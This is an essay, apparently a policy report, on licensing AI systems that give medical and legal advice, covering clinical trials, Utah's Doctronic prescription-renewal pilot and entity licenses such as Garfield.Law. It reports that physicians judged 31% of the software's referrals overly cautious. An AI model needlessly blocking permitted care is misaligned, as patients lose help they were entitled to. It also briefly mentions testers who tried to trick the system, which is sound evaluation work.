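Examiners also assume that people perform consistently. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) tests models on 5,000 realistic health conversations, using grading criteria written by 262 physicians. The company's o3 scored 60%, but its score fell by about a third when graders counted only the worst of 16 answers to each conversation, which could be the one a patient receives.

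### When members of the public use the chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment on medical advice that ArentFox Schiff cited. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what condition might be responsible and what to do about it, from self-care to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, one of two other models from 2024, or whatever source they would normally use.

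When tested alone with the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The group without a chatbot was no worse at choosing the right action and better at naming a relevant condition.

In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers examined closely, the user's first message left out some relevant information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two-thirds of all conversations, but they also mentioned wrong ones, and users often picked those. When two users described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

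Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with patients simulated by another model. The simulated patients got better results than real people did, and their results poorly predicted how real people would do. A licensing authority therefore could not rely on simulated patients alone to test an AI.

The percentages may not hold for current assistants, but the gap is harder to dismiss. The old models could give the right answer in 95% of cases, so better medical knowledge would not have helped much. To narrow the gap, a newer assistant would have to be better at asking for missing facts and making its main recommendation hard to misread.

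A newer product has also given unsafe advice in a test without real users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's health service on 60 written cases, with variations that produced 960 answers. The service underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. It advised some patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two, when they needed to go to a hospital immediately. It did better with textbook emergencies such as strokes. Because the researchers wrote the messages themselves, the test does not show how often real users receive such advice.

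### Trials with real patients

Trials in clinics are better evidence than exams, but most have measured something other than safety. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two Chinese medical centers. Before seeing a specialist, some talked to a chatbot that took their history and wrote a referral report. Their consultations were about 29% shorter, and the specialists found the reports useful, but a doctor still made every decision.

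Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested Google's AMIE system with 100 patients in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI in an ambulatory primary care clinic* (2026). The patients discussed their symptoms with AMIE before an appointment, while a physician watched and could stop the conversation, though none had to be stopped. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Blinded reviewers rated its plans about as safe as the doctors' plans but less practical and less cost-effective. The study had no comparison group of patients who saw a doctor without AMIE, and it was too small to detect uncommon harm.

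The largest study of AI advice in ordinary practice, in which OpenAI took part, tested a tool that advised clinicians rather than patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a tool built on GPT-4o that warned them of possible mistakes. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found that those clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they later felt better. The result suggests that a drop in errors found in records may produce a much smaller change in health, or one that takes longer to appear.

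For therapy, the best-known trial is of Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College. Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders either to Therabot or to a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% among depressed users, much more than on the waiting list. But a waiting list is a weak comparison, because people who get any attention tend to improve more than people who get none.

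Staff also read Therabot's conversations. They contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something inappropriate the chatbot had written. That is a substantial number for 106 people using it for a few weeks. The trial is good evidence that Therabot helps under supervision, but it also gives some reason to worry about using Therabot unsupervised.

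No comparable trial has tested AI legal advice with clients. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) found that AI tools made 127 law students faster and often better at legal tasks. The students had the training to recognize a bad argument, which a tenant facing eviction often lacks.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is running the closest thing to a medical residency for an AI. Doctronic, a company that offers free AI health advice and paid video visits with doctors, uses its software to renew prescriptions for people who live in Utah. It does so under a regulatory sandbox agreement that the state signed in October 2025 and announced in January 2026.

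The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called Doctronic "the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is more modest. In it, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce the ban on unlicensed practice against the software's renewals or against clinicians whose only role is to be the named prescriber. The agreement states that it is not an endorsement. Injured patients can still sue, and either side may end the arrangement at any time.

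A renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, a physician takes over.
3. The software asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and lab tests.
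4. It either approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The software may renew about 190 drugs, including birth control, blood thinners and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose.

Supervision loosens in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every decision before a prescription reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians still review every decision, but only afterward. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

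The first phase covers 250 patients and about 190 drugs, an average of little more than one patient per drug, so some drugs may not come up at all. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* describes a stricter rule of 250 reviews for each class of drug, but the signed agreement does not include it.

The agreement also lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no passing score. Utah corrected this omission in a later pilot with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

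Doctronic's main evidence before the pilot was a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, which its founders and their colleagues conducted. The software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of the visits, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. But urgent care mostly involves new complaints, while prescription renewals depend on how a long-term illness has changed.

### The medical board's protest

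Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot after it had begun. On April 20, 2026, eleven of its fourteen members called for an immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued, like Public Citizen, that every refill requires a new clinical judgment. It added that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal, that the board's role is advisory, and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch. It also criticized the members for writing their letter outside a public meeting. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, summarized the state's attitude as "no, you don't have a say in it" in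 ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

The state replied that each later phase would begin only after the software had proved safe in the one before. In those phases, physicians would check renewals soon after the software issued them, and eventually they would check only a random sample. The American College of Physicians objected specifically to renewals that no physician reviews when the software issues them.

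Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) addressed the medical argument in a policy memo. It noted that doctors often approve refills in batches with little individual review, and that a Utah pharmacist may already dispense a 30-day emergency refill without a prescriber's approval. It also cited an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so some patients may go without their medicine if they can't use Doctronic.

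But the office conceded part of the board's case in its memo. A patient's full record matters most in a long-term illness, and the pharmacy database shows only which prescriptions the patient has filled, not failing kidneys or a new pregnancy. The office considered making access to medical records compulsory but decided against it, because this would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and that the company write down why any patient declines both.

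The memo also proposed that Doctronic stop renewing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and that patients on certain blood thinners be required to have lab results on file and see a physician regularly. These conditions are hard to reconcile with the memo's earlier defense of the drug list, which was that it excluded drugs requiring routine lab monitoring. The office also wanted Doctronic to delete the statement in its terms of use that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".

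### The first five months

In May, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. The software recommended a renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the remaining 9%. Physicians considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

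Out of 100 requests, the software would recommend renewing 72, and the first physician would approve about 66 of those without asking for anything more. The software would refer the other 28, about nine of them unnecessarily.

Some accounts instead give an agreement rate of 97%. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, this is the share of cases in which at least one of two physicians found the renewal appropriate, and the second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information. This method can only raise the score, because the second physician apparently did not check the other 91% for mistakes the first had missed. Neither figure would meet the 98% standard Utah set for Legion, if the state counted agreement in the same way.

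The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. They were qualified and may have been careful, but their employer wanted the software to pass. The state has since arranged an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. This is encouraging, but two physicians can both approve a renewal that a blood test would have ruled out.

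About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying a "minor-to-moderate risk" at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, which the state considered unlikely to harm ordinary users. Researchers also found flaws in Doctronic's public chatbot that remained after they warned the company. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) notes that the Utah service has some safeguards of its own. The state did not yet have strong evidence of benefits, such as patients taking their medicines more regularly.

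Doctronic was still in the first phase in July and expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Its executives would not tell ABC News whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can adjust the software to approve more requests. This would reduce unnecessary referrals, but the early results would then be from an older version of the software.

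Relations with the medical board have improved, and the state has set up a joint working group with it. In October, Utah announced outside evaluators and further pilots covering acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on. The state's slides list a "digital residency" among its long-term options, in which the FDA would evaluate a system's training, the state would monitor its residency, and the licensing division would handle enforcement afterward.

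The original twelve months of Doctronic's pilot ended in October 2026, and the agreement allows one extension of up to a year. Nonalgorithmic described the pilot as still running on December 1, so Utah has presumably extended it. Under the state's draft law for 2027, a check made after the patient has received the output would not count as meaningful review, so Doctronic's second and third phases would count as autonomous care. The draft allows such care only inside the sandbox, and no sandbox agreement could waive malpractice liability.

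### How much 250 safe cases can prove

Even if none of the 250 patients in the first phase is seriously harmed, the true risk could still be well above zero, because a rare harm may not have happened yet.

If each case independently carries a risk *p* of serious harm, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If none occurs, the highest risk that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

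| Cases without serious harm | Highest plausible risk | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 | Google's AMIE study |
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 | Doctronic's first phase |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or 1 in 417 | Doctronic's first two phases |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | No trial of AI advice described above |

These are upper limits, so the real risk may be far lower. But 250 clean cases are too few to distinguish a system that seriously harms one patient in 100,000 from one that harms one in 100. At 100,000 renewals a year, the first would harm one patient and the second 1,000.

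Evidence would accumulate slowly in the third phase. If physicians review 5–10% of renewals, Doctronic would have to issue 300,000 to 600,000 renewals before physicians had checked 30,000. Trials on the necessary scale are possible. Sweden's MASAI trial of AI in breast screening enrolled more than 100,000 women, partly because its most important outcome, a cancer that appears between screenings, affects fewer than two women in 1,000.

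The rule of three also overstates the software's safety in the first phase, because physicians could block dangerous renewals before they injured anyone. A fairer test counts the renewals the software recommended that would have caused serious harm if nobody had stepped in. Doctronic had reported none at three months, but its own physicians did the rating, and the result has the same upper limit of 1.2% or more. Harm from a renewal may also take longer to appear than a 90-day supply lasts. Cases are not fully independent either, since a flaw in how the software handles one drug would affect every patient who takes it.

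Like a supervised trial of an AI, a doctor's residency can't rule out rare errors. A resident may treat a few thousand patients without a serious error, but the true rate could still be as high as one in a thousand. Boards accept this partly because they know a good deal about how trained doctors behave, and because one doctor can treat only so many people, whereas a model could renew more prescriptions in a week than a doctor does in a career.

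Regulators can learn more from the same number of cases if they choose them deliberately. Suppose one renewal request in 1,000 involves a dangerous drug interaction. A sample of 250 ordinary requests would probably include none. If examiners wrote 300 requests that all contained such an interaction, and the software caught every one, it would probably miss no more than 1% of them in practice. The risk of harming a patient in this way would then be at most about one in 100,000 per request. Such a test covers only the dangers that examiners think of, and it works only if the invented patients leave out information as real ones do.

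## Whether a license can attach to a model

Whenever Doctronic adjusts its prescribing software, Utah has to decide whether the earlier test results still count. Medical boards rarely face this problem, because a doctor who passes the exam at 28 is still the same person at 60. Licensing relies on that continuity, and on the doctor having one name, one disciplinary record and a career to lose. It isn't obvious that a model has any of these.

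### Which changes make a new licensee

The same model can give different advice in two services because other parts of each service shape its answers. The deployer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. The deployer may also connect tools, such as a program that sends prescriptions to a pharmacy, or a retrieval source, a collection of documents the model searches before answering, such as a hospital's treatment guidelines. Any of these can change while the model stays the same.

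A regulator therefore needs a rule for when a licensed system has become a different one. A reasonable test is whether the earlier results still predict the advice that users will get. Applied to common changes, it might work like this:

| Change | Nearest human equivalent | What the regulator might require |
|---|---|---|
| More copies of the same version | None | Nothing |
| New facts in an approved retrieval source | A doctor reads an updated guideline | A dated record |
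| A rewritten system prompt or a different retrieval source | A doctor joins a clinic with other rules | A repeat of the tests for the affected tasks |
| A tool that lets the model do something new | A surgeon takes up a new operation | Permission for a wider scope |
| A retrained or replaced model | A different doctor | A full set of new tests |

If the rule is too strict, it delays repairs. Suppose a developer improves its model every two weeks and the regulator takes 90 days to approve each version, which is the Cicero act's deadline for deciding on a new application. Six more versions would be waiting by the time the first was approved. A company that found its model recommending a dangerous dose would have to leave the fault in place for three months or shut the service down.

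If the rule on retesting is too loose, a company can pass with one system and sell another. Even a change that looks minor can matter. Betterment, a US company whose software manages people's investments, promised to check accounts daily for falling investments that it could sell to lower a client's tax bill. In January 2016 it began checking every other day, and it didn't return to daily checks until April 2019. Financial Planning reports that, by the regulator's estimate, the change cost 25,000 accounts $1.9 million in tax benefits. A rule that required new tests only for a new model would not have covered this change of schedule.

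Software that keeps learning from its users is even harder to license. *It's still 100% on me* (Mansi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of how US physicians see their liability for AI tools, notes that such software adapts to the choices of the physicians who correct it. Two hospitals could install identical copies and have different systems a year later. The study adds that the FDA has said it will not approve fully adaptive tools.

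Good records would at least let a regulator identify which version a patient used. The Cicero Institute's model act requires a company to keep each version for two years, including its prompts, so that the state can "replay" the logic behind a piece of advice. But the act makes an exception for other developers' models, so the state might have the prompts without the model that wrote the advice. Even with a complete copy, the replay might produce different advice, since language models usually choose their words partly at random.

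### Who a suspension hurts

A doctor who could lose a license has a reason to be careful with every patient. A model has no income or reputation to lose, so the threat of suspension can improve its advice only by making a company improve the model.

Companies respond to financial penalties, but a penalty that ruins one company may be trivial to another. The $50,000 minimum bond in the Cicero act might worry a startup but would be negligible for OpenAI. Suspension could close a startup with one product, much as it ends a doctor's practice, while a large developer would lose one line of business.

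The owners of a company that loses its license can also start another company with the same software. A doctor can't get around a lost license this way, because the record is kept under the doctor's own name. The Cicero act requires criminal background checks on anyone who owns at least 10% of an applicant, but those checks won't show that an owner's last company lost its license. A regulator would need to keep its own file on owners and the software they used.

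Another approach is to hold a named person responsible for the software, so that their career is at stake. This prevents errors only if that person can change or stop the software. The medical director of a company that rents its model from another developer can perhaps switch the service off, but can't retrain the model.

### Who owes the duties

A company can take on a professional's duty of confidentiality fairly easily, because it holds the records of users' conversations and a law can forbid it to sell or disclose them. The Cicero act does this by treating the licensed company as a health care provider under state privacy law.

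Loyalty is harder, because the company has shareholders as well as patients. The act requires companies with supervised or fully autonomous services to act "solely in the best clinical interest of the patient". They may not show advertisements during a clinical conversation or steer patients to their own pharmacy unless the patient benefits. The state may compare how often a service recommends its owner's affiliates with the regional average. If the rate is much higher, the state presumes unlawful steering and the company has to justify the difference.

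A medical board could rarely test a doctor's loyalty so thoroughly. But under the act, "enhanced convenience through vertical integration" counts as a benefit to the patient, and almost any company that owns a pharmacy could claim that.

Legal privilege, which lets a client keep conversations with a lawyer out of court, depends on there being a lawyer. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged, partly because Claude is not an attorney. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that an immigration tribunal made the first published comments on privilege and AI in an English judgment this year, in *Munir*. The tribunal also warned that lawyers who upload confidential documents to open AI tools should be referred to the data protection regulator.

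A legislature could extend privilege to licensed AI services. Someone would then have to refuse, on the client's behalf, to hand over the conversations when an opposing party demanded them. The company that stores the conversations could do this, but if only the model held a license, nobody would have the duty to refuse.

### One error repeated across a million users

Suppose a doctor who has 4,000 consultations a year doesn't know that two common drugs are dangerous together. The pair comes up in one consultation in 1,000, and one patient in ten who takes both suffers serious harm. Now suppose a model has the same gap in its knowledge and a million users who each consult it four times a year.

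| | One doctor | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations a year | 4,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Times the mistake occurs | 4 | 4,000 |
| Patients seriously harmed | 0.4 | 400 |

The doctor would harm one patient every two and a half years. The model would harm more than one a day.

This comparison is unfair to the model in one respect, since the model does the work of 1,000 doctors, who would also harm 400 patients a year if they all had the same gap. But doctors trained in different places tend to make different mistakes. If one in 20 had this gap, they would harm 20 patients a year, and a colleague or pharmacist might catch some of the errors. The model's other advice might still be better than the doctors', so the 400 cases don't show which is safer overall.

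A regulator can end the harm from the model much faster. Suspending the model prevents all 400 injuries, whereas suspending the doctor prevents less than one a year, and finding the other 49 doctors with the same gap could take decades. The model's mistake is also easier to find, because one company's records contain 4,000 examples of it.

The suspension would also stop 4 million consultations, nearly all of which wouldn't involve the two drugs. A suspended doctor's patients can go to colleagues, but a million people couldn't find 1,000 spare doctors on the same afternoon, and many would get no advice. Under these assumptions, the mistake seriously harms one patient in every 10,000 consultations. If the model prevents serious harm more often than that, for example by sending people with chest pain to a hospital, suspending it does more damage than the mistake.

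Regulators of AI therefore need to issue narrower orders than regulators of doctors do. They could order the company to block advice on the two drugs within hours, warn everyone who had asked about them, and return to an earlier version if that version lacked the fault. They would reserve full suspension for faults that nobody can isolate.

Betterment's case shows how long a repeated error can last when each loss is small. The every-other-day checks cost clients an average of $76 per account in tax benefits over more than three years. Few clients would notice the loss of benefits they had never seen, and fewer would sue over it.

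### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers, called weights, that training produced. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, alter it and pass it on. If a regulator revoked the model's license, the developer could take down the official copy but not recall the others. The people running those copies may be anonymous or abroad.

Open weights make a model easier to identify, though. A downloaded model doesn't change unless its user changes it, and a regulator can use a digital fingerprint to check whether a clinic is running the version the regulator tested. A clinic that rents a model over the internet has to trust the developer not to alter it, and may lose the tested version when the developer retires it.

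A license for services would cover clinics and companies that offer an open-weight model to the public, because they have an address and customers. The Cicero act takes this approach. It requires no license to develop, own or privately run a model, as long as nobody markets or deploys it as a clinical service for patient care. Neither the developer nor a person who asks a model on their own laptop about their own symptoms needs permission.

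This leaves private use unregulated, but so would a license for the model, since no regulator could enforce it on a laptop. A more serious gap is that a company in another country could offer an altered model on an anonymous website. Payment firms and app stores could refuse to deal with the company, but a free website may not need them.

### Companies that already hold licenses

Several regulators already grant entity licenses, which let a company advise the public through software or through staff who hold no professional license. The table compares these licenses with the Cicero act, which no state has passed.

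| License holder | Humans who must answer for it | What the regulator examines at the start | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US robo-adviser | A chief compliance officer runs its internal checks | The firm's filings, not its software | Fine, censure, loss of registration |
| Garfield.Law, England | Named solicitors, for every output | Its procedures and safeguards | Fine or loss of authorization; discipline of the solicitors |
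| Arizona legal-service company | A compliance lawyer | Its owners, plans and compliance lawyer | Fine, suspension, revocation |
| Utah legal-service company | Its managers and any lawyers involved | The proposed service and its risks to clients | Suspension or removal from the program |
| AI company under the Cicero act | A responsible official; a medical director for the more autonomous services | Insurance, bond and background checks, then performance during the provisional period | Fine, suspension, revocation |

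### Robo-advisers

A robo-adviser collects information about a client's income, goals and attitude to risk, then uses an algorithm to choose and manage investments. The company that runs it registers with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, or with states. The company owes its clients a fiduciary duty, which means it must put their interests first, and the SEC can inspect it and end its registration. Human advisers usually have to pass an exam, but the SEC doesn't test the algorithm before the company opens.

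Dechert's *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021) reports that nearly all the firms in a series of SEC inspections received letters listing deficiencies. Many had not tested whether their software's advice suited clients' goals. Some based the advice on questionnaires with only a few questions. More than half used contract terms that limited their liability in ways that might conflict with their fiduciary duty. The SEC's staff chose which firms to inspect, and a deficiency letter can concern paperwork, so the results don't show how many clients got bad advice.

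Inspectors also found that some firms did better, testing their algorithms at least every three months and telling compliance staff before making substantive changes. Firms that rented a platform from another company usually couldn't change the code, though many said the supplier told them when it made changes. The maker of an app built on OpenAI's model is in much the same position, and a license could require the model's developer to give the same notice.

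The SEC brought its first cases against robo-advisers in 2018. One of the two companies, Wealthfront, managed over $11 billion and had made false statements about a tax strategy, according to the SEC (2018). The SEC (2023) later found that Betterment's undisclosed change of schedule, a programming constraint and two coding errors together cost clients about $4 million in tax benefits. Betterment settled without admitting or denying the findings. It accepted a censure and a $9 million penalty, which went to the affected clients, and stayed in business.

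Betterment's penalty was more than twice its clients' loss, and the company could prevent a repetition. But the problems had begun seven years earlier. The SEC charged Betterment with failing to tell clients about them and with poor procedures and records, so it did not have to show that the software was incompetent.

Dechert, which advises investment firms, argues that rules built around a human adviser's trustworthiness fit software badly. Inspectors have tended to treat the consistency of automated advice as a failure to consider each client individually, although consistency is one of its advantages. Dechert's criticism of the rules is reasonable, but it doesn't excuse firms that never tested their algorithms.

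The SEC has since tightened the exemption that lets firms advising only online register with it instead of with states. Nearly half of the inspected firms that relied on the exemption did not qualify for it. Under the amendments, such a firm must have a working interactive website at all times and advise all its clients through it (SEC, 2024). The newest products raise a different problem, because AI agents can trade for customers as well as advise them. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that House Democrats wrote to the SEC about this in June 2026 and asked, among other things, how far the AI's developers should be accountable.

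### Garfield.Law

Garfield.Law helps English businesses collect unpaid debts of up to £10,000. A client uploads an invoice and a contract, and the software drafts a letter demanding payment and, if necessary, the documents for a small claims case. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, or SRA, authorized it as the first law firm to provide regulated services purely through AI.

The SRA asked how the firm would check quality, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest, but it did not give the software a bar exam. It required closer oversight at first. The software can't propose case law, because language models often invent it, and it needs the client's approval before each step. The firm must carry insurance, and named solicitors are responsible for all the software's outputs "and for anything that goes wrong".

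At first, this meant Philip Young, the solicitor who founded the firm, checked each document himself. In Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*, Young said the firm would hire more solicitors if it produced more documents than he could read. He also said 70–80% of letters demanding payment led to payment or another resolution without a court case.

In 2025, while the firm was growing, a High Court judge ruled in *Mazur* that staff who are not authorized lawyers could assist a solicitor with litigation but could not conduct it, even under supervision. Young replied that his software "is not a person" under the relevant act and so could not conduct litigation. OpenAI makes a similar argument against Nippon Life, but Young had a solicitor who was responsible for the work.

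The appeal gave firms like Garfield a better argument. In *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), the Court of Appeal held that the act separates the tasks of litigation from the direction and control of those tasks and responsibility for them. Unauthorized staff may perform any of the tasks if a solicitor supervises them properly and keeps the responsibility. The solicitor may need to approve risky steps in advance, but regular meetings and sample checks may be enough for routine work.

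The court was ruling on human staff, but its reasoning fits software well. Under the ruling, people who represent themselves have no right to hand the conduct of their case to an unauthorized third party, so a chatbot company with no solicitor could not defend itself by arguing that its client was self-represented. The SRA revised its guidance after the ruling. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* reports that firms may use AI to help with supervision, but an authorized individual must remain accountable for the process and the work.

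Garfield's results so far are modest and come from the firm itself. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that users had started more than 600 claims by mid-2026 and the firm had "recovered or resolved" more than £500,000 in just over a year. That is roughly £800 per claim, and "resolved" could include claims that users settled for less than the debt. In Garfield's first trial, a freelance consultant won £7,000. The software prepared the case, including four witness statements, and a human barrister argued it.

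In a television test, a trainee solicitor and Garfield each prepared documents for a builder who was owed £4,500. The trainee took four hours, at a cost of £1,080 with tax, nearly a quarter of the debt. Garfield took under ten minutes and charged £120. A senior lawyer who didn't know which was which preferred the trainee's documents because they contained more information, but the builder said he would choose Garfield.

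In February 2026 the SRA authorized a second such firm, LawFairy, which assesses whether people qualify for visas and citizenship. It applies coded rules to objective criteria and refers to a human any questions of judgment, such as whether an applicant is credible. In *Future of law*, Thomas (2026) quotes the lawyer Sönke Lund, who doubts that complaints systems are ready for disputes in which no individual lawyer exercised judgment. Young told Thomas that Garfield's lawyers so rarely changed its work that the human reviewer "might be more a risk factor than a benefit".

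If Young is right, the solicitor's job at such a firm will change from checking documents to taking responsibility for a system. The SRA would still have someone to discipline. The SRA's warning notice *Misuse of AI* states that reliance on AI output is no defense for a lawyer who gives a court false citations. According to New Law Journal, the SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse across the profession in the year to July 2026 and is still investigating some of them. Neither firm has yet had a publicized failure that would test the arrangement.

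### Utah and Arizona

Most American states forbid anyone but lawyers to own a law firm or share its fees. A technology company therefore can't sell legal services directly, even if it employs lawyers. Arizona's Supreme Court abolished this rule from 2021 and began licensing "alternative business structures", which nonlawyers may own. Each must have a compliance lawyer who is licensed in Arizona and can face discipline if the company breaks professional rules. More than 100 companies have obtained the license, including the online document company LegalZoom and an affiliate of the accounting firm KPMG.

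Utah's Supreme Court began a broader experiment in 2020. Its legal sandbox, separate from the one that covers Doctronic, can also waive the ban on unauthorized practice, so a company may offer help from software or from trained people who are not lawyers. The court's staff rate each service by its risk to clients. Services that don't involve a lawyer are monitored more closely, and companies regularly report what they have done and any complaints.

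Both programs have produced few complaints about harm, which is mildly encouraging, but clients don't complain about mistakes they don't notice. Most of the licensed companies also rely on lawyers to do the legal work, so their record is better evidence about outside ownership than about software. Utah later narrowed its program to services that reach people with little access to lawyers, and many companies left. Neither state requires software to pass a test of legal competence.

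### The Cicero act's responsible official

The Cicero act also pairs a company with named humans, but they carry less responsibility than Garfield's solicitors. The "designated responsible official" receives legal notices, certifies the company's reports and can commit the company to complying with orders. This person need not be a clinician and does not count as practicing medicine. The medical director oversees the scope of the service, its safety procedures and the rules for referring patients to humans, but is not automatically liable for what the AI does. One physician may hold both posts.

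This division makes sense where nobody could review each answer. A physician liable for every mistake in 4 million consultations would either refuse the job or demand enormous insurance. Mansi and colleagues interviewed 19 physicians about a hypothetical AI tool for choosing drugs and found that uncertainty about legal liability would lead them to avoid its recommendations. Garfield's solicitors can accept full responsibility partly because the largest debt is £10,000.

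The rule on individual answers may leave the medical director with little reason to challenge the company. The act could keep that rule and still make the director liable for their own decisions, such as approving a release after seeing failed tests, but it doesn't clearly do so.

The act does provide for a company's closure better than medical licensing provides for the closure of a practice. Each company must name a successor to hold patients' records and must transfer those records within 72 hours if it fails or loses its license. It must also keep insurance for claims that arrive later. If the company does nothing, the state may seize its bond and carry out the plan. Patients would keep their records but would still need someone to treat them.

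### Firm, deployment, workflow or model

Bergman objects to reviewing only the AI model. Discussing a White House plan to examine powerful models before release, Bergman told Penn LDI that "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". The experiment by Bean and colleagues supports this. The models identified conditions far more often when tested alone than people did when using them, so testing only the models would have missed most of what went wrong.

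Supporters of testing the model itself, such as Bressman and colleagues, can reply that some faults are in the model and so are present in every deployment. A rural clinic with 1,000 patients is unlikely to discover a fault that harms one patient in 10,000, and 500 such clinics could each miss it. An examiner could find it for all of them by testing the model once with cases chosen to expose it. Usually only the developer can then correct the fault. Bergman's own plan partly accommodates this argument, because it starts with exams for the model and then licenses a system for one setting.

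The two kinds of test reveal different faults, so a regulator has reason to use both, but that doesn't mean both should lead to a license. The developer could give its test results to every deployer, as the FDA's proposed master files would allow, and the license could cover only the finished service. If 5,000 clinics used the same system in nearly the same way, however, licensing each deployment would require 5,000 full reviews that mostly repeated one another. A regulator could instead approve a standard setup and review only the clinics that depart from it.

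A license could also attach to the supervised workflow. In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026) suggests credentials for particular ways of working with AI, or credentials that make a professional strictly liable for any AI output they sign. Lovén cites the precedent of aviation, where a pilot needs a separate "type rating" for certain aircraft. By analogy, a physician might need a rating to supervise an AI that renews prescriptions.

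This would suit Garfield in its first months, or a clinic where a doctor approves each plan. But it depends on effective supervision, and the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that people reliably catch a machine's rare errors. It also doesn't help once the human stops reviewing individual cases. Even in aviation, regulators don't just rate the pilot but also certify the aircraft's design and license the airline that flies it.

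A company is the most practical holder of the license. It can be sued and can pay, it can change or stop the service, and it can owe duties that a model can't. But the robo-advisers show that holding a company responsible doesn't ensure that it tests its software. The conditions of a company's license would need to specify the tasks, the setting, the tested version and which changes require new tests. The model would be listed in the license much as an aircraft is listed in an airline's permit.

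Medical boards haven't yet settled on an approach. *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* describes a group that will draft recommendations, particularly on AI that works with little or no direct physician supervision. The group doesn't appear to have published any as of early December 2026.

General-purpose assistants fit all these arrangements as poorly as they fit device review. A license would have to list the service's tasks, but ChatGPT's users choose those tasks as they use it.

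## Whether licensing state by state suits software

### What borders do to human professionals

A doctor in Chicago who treats a patient in Idaho by video needs Idaho's permission. Several states have made that permission easier to get, and economists have measured how access to care changed afterward.

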